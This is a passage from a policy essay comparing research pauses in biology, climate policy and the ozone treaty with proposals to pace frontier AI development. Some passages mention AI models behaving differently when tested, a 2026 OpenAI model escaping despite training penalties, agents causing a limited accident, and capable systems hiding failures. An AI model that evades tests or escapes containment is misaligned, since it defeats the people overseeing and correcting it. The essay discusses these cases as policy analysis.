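Researchers answered some safety questions quickly. In June 1975, British researchers reported that the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* lasted only a few days in the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. The experiment did not require recombinant DNA, so researchers could have done it with or without a halt. Two years later, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting pieces of DNA would not turn this strain into an epidemic germ.

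The most direct test came later still, with results published in 1979. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH led a team that put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some forms of the purified DNA could infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics took this as evidence that the risk was not zero.

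Berg's committee had asked everyone to defer this experiment, among others, because it joined DNA from an animal virus to self-copying bacterial DNA. It was also the best way to evaluate the hazard, so scientists could not have made that evaluation if they had deferred all such experiments until the hazard was understood. Martin and Rowe's team got around the problem by working in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former centre of the US biological weapons programme. Some AI safety research has the same difficulty, because the most informative models to study are also the ones most worth restricting.

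NIH began relaxing its guidelines in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice. The system of matching containment to risk has lasted much longer. NIH did not propose replacing the guidelines until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* proposed a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research.

The halt therefore lasted for the first seven months of about four and a half years of unusually strict control. During the halt, scientists ranked experiments by risk, drew up a containment plan and agreed to follow it. The weakened strain, the Falmouth meeting and the polyoma experiments all came later, when most work had resumed but the riskiest was still restricted. This favours pacing research with graded limits over stopping it completely, at least where researchers can study the danger safely in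 a few well-protected places.

The hazard also seems to have been small, so we can't conclude from this case that the halt prevented a disaster, or that seven months would have been enough if the bacteria had been as dangerous as people feared. But scientists did stop before anyone had been hurt, which is rare, and the halt did not ruin the field.

### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, but experiments on H5N1 bird flu made the term notorious. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In late 2011, a US advisory board reviewed two papers by teams that had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

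In January 2012, the researchers and their colleagues, 39 in all, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They resumed shortly before the US government issued rules for funding the work, but after it had shown them a draft.

Two years later, federal laboratories shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain an enhanced virus. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in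 mammals. It stopped work already under contract and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, according to a U.S. Government FAQ (2014). Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, put the final number at 21 and said 10 of those projects later received funding through exemptions. Computer modelling and surveillance of natural viruses could continue.

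### Protective work that stopped

The pause's clearest mistake was to cover work that would have let researchers test MERS vaccines and drugs in mice. MERS had killed many people in the Middle East, but the virus doesn't make ordinary mice ill, so they could not be used for these tests. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher, was altering the virus to sicken mice. He told NPR that this probably made it more dangerous to them, and the pause covered anything that might make the virus more dangerous in any mammal.

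KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that some of the MERS researchers got permission to resume in December, two months after the pause began. Even Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, supported letting the coronavirus work go ahead, because nobody was trying to make those viruses spread more easily among people. The delay was fairly short, but officials could have avoided it by asking coronavirus researchers about their work before defining which research to pause.

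The complaint about influenza is harder to assess. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two bird flu teams, told NPR (2014) that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. Critics thought this research had little protective value. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the research's expected benefits had yet to appear while the risks remained. Both sides could be right, because some projects may help improve vaccines and drugs while others may not.

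The exemptions are some evidence of how well the pause was targeted. Officials could exempt a project only if the research was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and they exempted nearly half the paused projects. Either they applied the test strictly and the pause had stopped a lot of valuable work, or they applied it loosely and let risky work continue.

### A thousand pages of risk assessment

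The government used the pause to deliberate. It planned two public symposia, a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) and a new policy, but no programme of laboratory experiments to make the research safer.

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to compare the risks of modified viruses with those of natural ones. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, divided the eight-month study into laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. The assessment was unusually detailed and came to about 1,000 pages. The supporting papers for Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) cover earthquake risk, the durability of culture flasks and how much air a duck breathes in a minute.

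Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in the Netherlands had done the other bird flu experiment, predicted in 2014 that whatever the numbers turned out to be, the decision would "still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere". He was largely right. The draft report from NSABB's working group, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies might need extra oversight, and recommended that officials judge those case by case. It also recommended that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents. Such data would have helped greatly in estimating the risk of an accident, and the government could have started collecting it in 2014.

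The working group's most useful contribution was a better definition of research of concern. The definition was based on whether an experiment was likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, rather than on which virus the researcher started with. Making MERS more harmful to mice would not have met it.

### The policy that ended it

On 19 December 2017, NIH lifted the pause because its parent department had adopted a new framework for reviewing proposals to create enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Senior officials would review each proposal against eight criteria. For example, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and there had to be no safer, equally effective way to answer the research question.

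Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter control, called the framework "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. He doubted that the criterion requiring that no safer method could answer the research question would stop much. Whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets can be answered only by doing the dangerous experiment, so a study of that question always meets the criterion.

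Over the next seven years, officials reviewed four proposals. They approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of another and rejected the last. Epstein says people who had helped write the policy were surprised that so few proposals were reviewed. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some probably misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. But if even a fraction were right, most of the research the policy was meant to cover was never reviewed.

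### US policy since May 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order required funding agencies to suspend such work and gave officials 120 days to replace a broader oversight policy from 2024. The White House approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

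The new policy bans federal funding for seven categories of research instead of just adding reviews. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the bans cover work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity, the revival of extinct pathogens, and "mirror life". Mirror life would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, and in theory it could threaten all life on Earth. A new board will review any proposal that might fall into a banned category, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies were due to put the policy into effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

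The complaints resemble those of 2014. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. All 40 projects were to stay suspended under the new policy. Lipsitch thinks the policy is worded so vaguely that it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is intended to discourage all research into infectious disease.

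### Exit conditions

The condition for ending a pause affects what people work on during it. Berg's committee asked scientists to wait until they had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate methods of preventing the new DNA from spreading. By the time of Asilomar, they had made little progress on evaluation, so they resumed work relying on containment. Anyone who wanted to do the restricted experiments then had a reason to help develop weakened bacteria, which the scientists agreed to share freely.

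The 2014 pause was to end once the government adopted a policy. Only officials could meet that condition, however safe virologists made their experiments, and officials lost little by being late. They had planned six months for the advice and three for writing the policy, but the advice took 19 months and the policy another 19. The pause could also end before the policy had been shown to work. Inglesby said in 2017 that he would have liked to see the framework working first. If officials had required that, they might have noticed much sooner how few proposals were reaching them.

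These pauses lasted longer than planned. The 2012 pause was scheduled for 60 days but lasted a year, and the 2014 pause was supposed to take less than a year but took more than three. This partly supports critics who fear that an AI pause would drag on, although both pauses ended. The 2025 suspension of 40 projects fits their fear better, because a lasting ban followed the temporary suspension.

A good condition for ending an AI pause would therefore let safety researchers meet it through their own work and let someone else check that they had. It should apply separately to each kind of work, so that harmless projects don't have to wait for the most dangerous ones. NIH's limit of one cell in 100 million had all these features. OpenAI's condition in September 2026, that it be confident in its additional safeguards, lacked an outside check.

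Setting such a number for AI is much harder. Curtiss's team could measure directly whether its bacteria died without the chemical they needed. A capable AI model, unlike bacteria, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A company could require that a model make no escape attempts in 10,000 tests, but these would cover only the situations that the testers had thought of. An AI exit condition based on containment would also need regular retesting as models improve, whereas a weakened strain of *E. coli* stays weak unless it mutates.

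### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the pause | Scientists | The US government, as funder | Individual companies |
| Exit condition | Better evaluation or containment | A new policy | Mostly the company's own judgment |
| Actors | A small research field | 21 projects | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
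| Commercial pressure | Almost none yet | Little | Enormous |
| How easily others could see the work | Mainly through publication | Through grant records | Data centres are visible, algorithms are not |

Commercial pressure is the largest difference between the recombinant DNA pause and a pause in AI development. The scientists at Asilomar noted in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a rival, but nobody had to explain the delay to investors. This changed quickly. Herbert Boyer, who signed the request for a halt in 1974, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech less than two years later. Berg's committee might have had much more trouble getting everyone to cooperate in 1977. The analogy would suggest slowing a technology before an industry forms around it, which is no longer possible for AI.

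The government's power over virologists also came from funding their work, since it could stop an experiment by withholding a grant, without passing a law. Every US policy on these pathogens since 2012 has applied only to research with government funding or at institutions that receive it, and Epstein explains that covering private research would take new legislation or new regulations under existing laws. Leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so they resemble the private laboratories that these policies left out. Anyone who cites the gain-of-function pause as a precedent for AI therefore has to explain how the government would enforce a pause without relying on grants.

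Like the field covered by the 1974 moratorium, AI has a small number of leading actors, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate. AI development is also easier to detect in one respect, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, while scientists can do dangerous work on viruses in an ordinary-looking laboratory. But biologists in 1974 did their research in order to publish it. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to keep the results secret or admit to breaking it, whereas AI companies often keep their best results secret anyway.

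These cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember Asilomar because scientists cooperated, and they may never hear of a proposed moratorium that everyone ignored. Time's *Doomsday* describes a less successful appeal from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and other physicists followed. That appeal came amid military rivalry, as a request to slow AI would, and one group's refusal was enough to defeat it for a while.

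The bias matters less for government pauses because there are so few of them. Rocco Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, said in MPR News' *Debate over bird flu research moratorium flares up again* (2016) that there were "very few examples" of the government ending research funding over safety. But having so few examples is also a reason for caution. The two cases here show that a pause is possible and how a badly chosen exit condition goes wrong, but they are too few to show how often pauses succeed. Unlike the effort to save the ozone layer, neither involved an industry with products to protect.

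## Early and late action on climate change and the ozone layer

The history supports only part of a common argument for dealing with AI risk in advance. People who make this argument often point to climate change, where governments put off acting despite decades of warning from scientists, and everyone is now living with the results. Governments learned about climate change fairly early, and some began to prepare for it, but they did little to restrict the fuels that caused it. They did restrict the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though scientists were still arguing about what had caused the worst of the damage.

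### Climate warnings and emissions

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1896 | The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculates how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature |
| 1965 | Scientific advisers warn the US president about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels |
| 1979 | A US scientific panel estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5–4.5°C |
| 1988 | Governments set up an international panel to assess climate science |
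| 1992 | Countries sign a UN climate convention without binding limits on emissions |
| 1997 | The Kyoto Protocol sets binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratifies it |
| 2015 | In the Paris Agreement, nearly every country promises to set its own target |

In 2025, the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest emissions report. That is over 50% more than in 1990. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

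On current policies, the world will be 2.8°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation. If countries keep all their latest pledges, it will be 2.6°C warmer, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported on 21 October. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C on current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier.

The response to climate change was partly anticipatory. Climate models from the 1970s and 1980s predicted later warming fairly well, and governments signed the 1992 convention before most people could have noticed any warming themselves. Solar power was not originally developed to address climate change. Engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of an American telephone company, built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954 to power remote telephone equipment. Satellites were the first major use, and governments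 paid for much more research after the oil crises of the 1970s. Germany and other countries later subsidised solar panels partly for the climate's sake. Panels now cost less than 1% of what they did in the mid-1970s, largely because manufacturers got better at making them as they made more.

Much of the rest was reactive, such as the flood defences and heatwave plans that governments introduced after disasters. Limits on fossil fuels have mostly come late or not at all.

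Early research helped make solar power cheap, but that alone has not been enough to cut global emissions. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, yet emissions from fossil fuels still rose slightly in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Clean energy can meet new demand without replacing any fossil fuels. Similarly, companies could adopt better safety methods for some AI systems while building others that nobody knows how to make safe.

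Delay has made climate goals harder to reach. A plan that started in 2019 needed emissions cuts of 5.0% a year to keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C goal. The best plan still available needs cuts of 5.7% a year from 2025, and warming would still peak at 1.7–1.8°C. It would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century.

But late action on the climate is still worth taking. Another five years of emissions at the present rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so acting five years late makes the result somewhat worse. Some of the damage may be permanent, especially to ice sheets and coral reefs, but further cuts never become useless. If people lost control of AI for good, later safety work would be useless. If such a loss is a realistic possibility, the case for early action is stronger for AI than for climate change.

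### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone from CFCs, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these chemicals drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

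The first response was preventive and surprisingly quick. In 1975, the consumer goods company Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and others followed. The United States banned most CFC sprays by 1978. Pump sprays were a cheap alternative, so most users could easily give up CFC sprays, but the change hurt producers. European companies went on making CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). World CFC production dipped, then began rising again in the early 1980s, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

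Critics of a unilateral AI slowdown similarly predict that restraint in one country would help rivals elsewhere. But the American ban also helped build support for a treaty, because American companies that had lost part of their market to Europeans now had a reason to want rules that covered everyone. DuPont, the largest producer, supported the eventual treaty on condition that its European competitors could not gain an advantage from it.

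In the early 1980s, better science seemed to show that the danger from CFCs was small. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1983 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation, and plans to restrict other uses of CFCs stalled. Then, in 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists had expected a slow decline and could not explain such a large, rapid loss.

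In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by about the end of the century. At the time, scientists were still debating whether CFCs or natural causes had produced the ozone hole over Antarctica. Measurements from aircraft soon afterwards provided strong evidence that CFCs were the cause, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

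The ozone treaty was partly reactive because it followed visible damage, but governments signed it before they had proof of the cause and before most of the expected skin cancers had occurred. They knew less about the ozone hole in 1987 than about global warming in 1997, when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, so stronger evidence can't explain why the ozone treaty worked better. A more likely explanation is that fewer than half a dozen large companies made most CFCs and expected to profit from selling the replacements.

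### Research when regulation seemed unlikely

DuPont began looking for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s. Its scientists found several candidates, but each was either too toxic or too expensive. When the threat of regulation receded in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding the work. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) explains that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more while they could still buy CFCs.

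DuPont reconsidered in 1986. Two of its scientists concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested, and its managers expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted. Ordinary CFCs were also no longer very profitable. The company decided to support international limits and moved decisively towards substitutes, which it could sell at higher prices and with fewer competitors.

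Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, measured how research changed across the whole field by tracking mentions of 14 possible substitutes in American patents and scientific articles. Mentions in both were low and flat before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards. To rule out a general boom in chemistry, Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. By this method, the treaty raised patents on substitutes by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which uses a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gave increases of 135% and 180%.

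The two methods give different results, so it is better not to rely on any exact figure, but even the lower estimates are large. Patents rose gradually instead of jumping in 1987, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable. Patents rose by a similar amount for chemicals that never appeared in consumer goods, so pressure from shoppers was probably not the main cause.

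The treaty's effect is harder to separate from the effects of other events at the time. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989. By then, scientists had linked the ozone hole to CFCs and DuPont had announced that it would stop making them. If research takes two or three years to produce a patent, some of the work behind the increase probably began in 1986, when DuPont expected regulation but there was no treaty yet. The combined evidence shows that research responded to the prospect of restrictions, whichever restrictions companies expected.

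Governments also set the deadline before companies had done most of the practical work on substitutes, which contradicts the common claim that CFCs could be banned only because good substitutes already existed. Chemists had known about most of the candidate molecules for decades, but companies still had to test their toxicity, work out how to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty, company officials said that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

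### What this means for the parallel approach

The parallel approach relies on safety research to keep up with capabilities without restricting them. The ozone case suggests that companies will neglect research that costs money, helps everyone and has no customers, unless they expect a rule to require it. Some AI safety research does have customers, since people will pay for a model that follows instructions. Research on failures that will appear only in much more capable systems is more like the search for CFC substitutes in 1982.

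AI safety researchers have other sources of support, though. Dugoua knows of no grants or subsidies for research on CFC substitutes, whereas donors and governments pay for some AI safety research, and many people in AI companies want to do it whether or not it is profitable. The number of safety researchers grew quickly without strict regulation. Without any regulation, there would therefore probably still be some safety research, but too little, especially on unprofitable problems.

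To encourage research, a restriction also has to be hard to meet without it. The American ban on CFC sprays led to hardly any patents on substitutes because companies could switch to pumps. Similarly, an AI company can comply with a 14-day waiting period without doing any safety research. Requiring the company to show that a model cannot escape its test environment would give it a commercial reason to solve that problem. A rule that slows development may do nothing to encourage safety research, and vice versa.

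Some solutions came from outside the companies that had caused the problem. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning with water, or developed circuit boards that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont's replacement solvent. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* reported that Petroferm, a small Florida company, also developed a solvent. An AI rule might have a similar effect if it let independent companies sell monitoring or security methods to the large developers.

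The Montreal Protocol started with a modest cut and became stricter as substitutes improved. Dugoua argues that this gradual tightening was essential to its success. A small but binding limit made companies innovate, which lowered the expected cost of a stricter limit, so governments could then agree to one. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty discouraged them from free-riding. Controls on chip exports might provide similar pressure in an AI agreement, although China is working to make its own chips.

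The main difficulty in copying this approach is time. Governments took three years to move from halving CFC use to planning a complete phase-out, and a rich country could safely keep making some CFCs in the meantime. People who expect superintelligence by early 2028 do not think they have three years. They may still want to start with a modest rule, but it would need to become stricter within months.

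Replacing CFCs was a good solution, but some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later had to restrict those too. This mistake was tolerable because they had decades to correct it.

### Learning first or acting first

Climate economists have studied when it makes sense to wait for better information. In the early 1990s, Alan Manne and Richard Richels compared a government that can "learn, then act" with one that must "act, then learn". They treated early cuts in emissions as insurance. The amount worth buying depends on how soon research will resolve the uncertainty and how cheap clean technology is likely to become.

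*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains how two kinds of irreversibility affect when to act. Waiting may allow permanent environmental damage, which is a reason to act early, but acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the two. A hazard has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 100 and is otherwise harmless. Preventing it costs 30. In ten years, research will show whether it is harmful.

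- Acting now costs 30 whatever the research shows.
- Waiting costs 30 only if the hazard proves harmful, or 15 on average. But by then some of the damage may be unavoidable. If that share is *L*, waiting costs 15 + 50*L* on average.

| Damage locked in by waiting | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Acting now, if half the cost is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
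| 20% | 25 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 22.5 |

If the government can't recover any of the money it spends, acting now is better only when waiting would lock in more than 30% of the damage. The last column assumes that the government gets half its money back if the hazard proves harmless, which lowers the threshold to 15%.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) works out the general theory behind this trade-off. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which pollution is permanent. If controlling pollution involves no sunk costs, the faster people expect to learn, the less they should pollute now. If there are sunk costs, uncertainty could either raise or lower the amount they should pollute now. Later studies of greenhouse gases have disagreed about whether the irreversibility of pollution or of spending on controls matters more.

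Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. A government decides when to make a permanent, costly cut in pollution, while the harm from each tonne rises and falls unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the cut as soon as its benefits match its cost. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the harm is larger by a factor of

*b* / (*b* − 1)

where *b* is the positive solution of ½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) = *r* if the harm has no upward or downward trend. Here *σ* is how much the harm varies from year to year and *r* is the discount rate. If *r* is 4% and *σ* is 20%, *b* is 2, so the harm has to be twice as large as usual to justify the cut. If *σ* is 40%, it has to be almost four times as large.

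This result may not count against early limits on AI, even though the harm from AI is extremely uncertain. The model assumes that the government can always see how bad the harm currently is and can act before it gets much worse, and neither may be true of AI. A pause is also easier to reverse than the investments Pindyck had in mind, since a company can restart training, though it can't recover lost time or a lost lead. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) argues that any chance of reaching an irreversible limit in climate change adds to the value of acting early.

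The example above also assumes that research will definitely give an answer. If waiting makes 20% of the damage unavoidable and research has only a 50% chance of succeeding, waiting costs 32.5 on average, which is more than acting now. This is because, if the research fails, the government still has no answer after ten years and has to pay for prevention anyway, at an average total cost of 40. In this example, waiting is better only if research is more than about 67% likely to succeed. The ozone record shows the risk of relying on research, because nearly a decade of it after 1974 left scientists mistakenly more confident that the danger was small.

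There is usually a cheaper option than full prevention. Suppose waiting would lock in half of the damage, but spending 5 now on preparations would reduce the locked-in share to 10%. The average cost would then be 25, compared with 30 for acting at once and 40 for waiting without preparing. The equivalent for AI would be preparing early for a later slowdown, for example by setting up inspections and a legal power to halt training.

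### A tax and a research subsidy

Economists have also asked whether governments should restrict a harmful technology or pay for research into a better one. In Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, the best policy does both. The model has a dirty technology and a clean one, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers prefer to work on the technology that is already ahead, because improvements to it earn more.
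2. If the dirty technology starts ahead, it attracts most of the research and its lead grows.
3. A tax on pollution reduces the harm now and makes clean research somewhat more attractive.
4. A subsidy for clean research moves researchers directly, so the tax does not have to be high enough to do that as well.
5. Once the clean technology is ahead, researchers choose it without help, so the policy can be temporary.

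Acemoglu writes in *Climate Change and Technology* that a tax alone would have to be so high to redirect research that people would give up too much consumption in the short run. With a subsidy alone, people would keep polluting until the clean technology caught up. The two work best together because they correct different failures. Polluters ignore the harm they do to others, and researchers ignore the benefits of their work to later researchers.

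In this model, delaying the switch to clean research postpones the point at which clean technology catches up by more than the delay itself, because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing. Suppose that the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one and that research improves whichever technology gets it by 5% a year. If all research switches to clean technology today, clean technology catches up in 14 years. If the switch comes ten years later, the dirty technology is 3.3 times as productive by then, and catching up takes another 24 years. The ten-year delay postpones catching up by 20 years.

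Some evidence suggests that researchers do respond in this way. Aghion's *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* reports that car companies innovate more in clean technology, and less in dirty technology, when the price of fuel, including tax, is higher. Companies that have innovated in clean technology before also tend to keep doing so.

The same reasoning supports restricting risky AI development while funding safety research. Funding alone leaves the danger in place until the research succeeds, and researchers may have little reason to work on safety if the only policy is a restriction. AI companies also have the same incentive to build on whichever design is ahead. If that design is hard to make safe, every year of improvements to it makes it harder for a safer one to compete.

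The model's optimistic conclusion that a temporary policy can be enough requires the clean technology to replace the dirty one, as solar panels can replace a coal plant. Most AI safety research today is more like fitting filters to the plant's chimney, because it produces methods that developers add to the AI systems they were going to build anyway, rather than a rival kind of AI. If each new generation of systems needs new safety methods, the policy can never end. People who want temporary restrictions therefore have a special reason to fund research on AI designs that are safe from the start, though nobody knows whether such designs could compete.

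A tax is also harder to design for AI than for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so governments can tax every tonne equally. But developers may use an hour of computing to serve a harmless customer, test a safeguard or train a dangerous model. A tax on all compute would be easy to collect but would also make safety research more expensive. If the tax covered only capabilities research, someone would have to decide which projects count.

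### Fixing problems as they appear

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that people cannot handle such risks by trial and error. With most dangers, a society can see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. A disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects leaves no chance to apply the lessons. Bostrom concluded that people must foresee these risks and be willing to pay for prevention before experiencing them.

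Rohin Shah was more hopeful in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Before taking other people's opinions into account, Shah very roughly guessed that there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. Shah's main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so developers would see problems in weaker systems and fix them properly rather than hide the symptoms and release the system again. They would also have a strong motive to do so, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

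These views conflict less than they seem. Bostrom's argument is that we can't learn from an existential catastrophe, which still allows for learning from smaller accidents that come first. Shah's argument holds only if such accidents happen, resemble the catastrophe and leave enough time for a proper repair. A 90% chance of avoiding extinction is also not very reassuring, since the remaining 10% would justify an enormous effort to reduce it.

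The events of 2026 support Shah on two points. AI agents caused a serious but limited accident before anything worse happened, and OpenAI improved its monitoring in response. OpenAI also abandoned a training run after the escape in September, which was closer to fixing the underlying problem than to hiding its symptoms.

The same events also show how this approach could fail, since penalties in training had not stopped that model from escaping. Developers can correct only the failures they notice, and a more capable system might behave well until they could no longer stop it. Climate change does not pose this problem, because measuring carbon dioxide does not change how it behaves.

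Once AI can cause a catastrophe, repairs also have to work every time. If each new generation of models has a 2% chance of a fatal flaw that developers miss, the chance of disaster over ten generations is about 18%. Someone who trusts developers to fix most problems can still reasonably want more time between generations, so that developers can find the problems they missed.

Shah's view is plausible if AI develops gradually, which partly depends on policy. If automated AI research greatly speeds up progress, developers may have only weeks between a minor accident and a serious one. Slowing development at that stage would help the reactive approach work. Pacing can therefore appeal even to people who trust developers to learn from mistakes.

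### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared when the danger arrives, or too late to prevent it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, stressed that sudden jumps in capability would make waiting especially risky.

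More evidence does not always lead to action. Scientists became steadily more certain about climate change after 1990, but global emissions kept rising. In *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*, Shah (2026) reports that Anne Olhoff, who helped write the latest UN report, said the world was now facing the consequences of decades of delay. Delay also gave companies and consumers time to invest more in fossil fuels, so they had more to lose from restrictions. AI investors are in a similar position because their commitments grow every year.

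One way to reduce the dilemma is to decide in advance which evidence will lead to which response. In 1975, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it did not define "credible" or "significant", and it left the judgment to itself. The company announced a phase-out 13 years later, less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. By then, it also expected to make money from substitutes. A similar promise from an AI company would be more useful if it named particular test results and let someone outside the company judge them.

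Governments can also pay for better evidence before they decide whether to restrict anything. Before the Montreal Protocol, the chemical industry had set up a reliable system for reporting CFC production. In 1986, this let DuPont's scientists see that growth in other uses had cancelled out the cut in CFC use in spray cans. Outside evaluators and disclosures of how companies use their chips could provide similar evidence about AI. Such measures would be useful even if the danger proved small, because people could stop worrying sooner.

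### Where the comparison fails

| | Climate change | Ozone layer | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades | Years to decades | Possibly months |
| Reversibility | Partial and very slow | Mostly, over several decades | Good for ordinary accidents, perhaps none after a loss of control |
| Warning signs | Gradual and easy to measure | Sudden but easy to measure | Some accidents, though capable systems might hide others |
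| Who bears the harm | Mainly poorer people and later generations | People everywhere | Potentially everyone, including developers |
| Number of actors | Billions of users and nearly every country | Fewer than six large producers | A few leading companies, with others close behind |

AI development involves relatively few actors, which makes it more like ozone depletion than climate change. This advantage may not last if cheaper methods let many more groups build dangerous systems.

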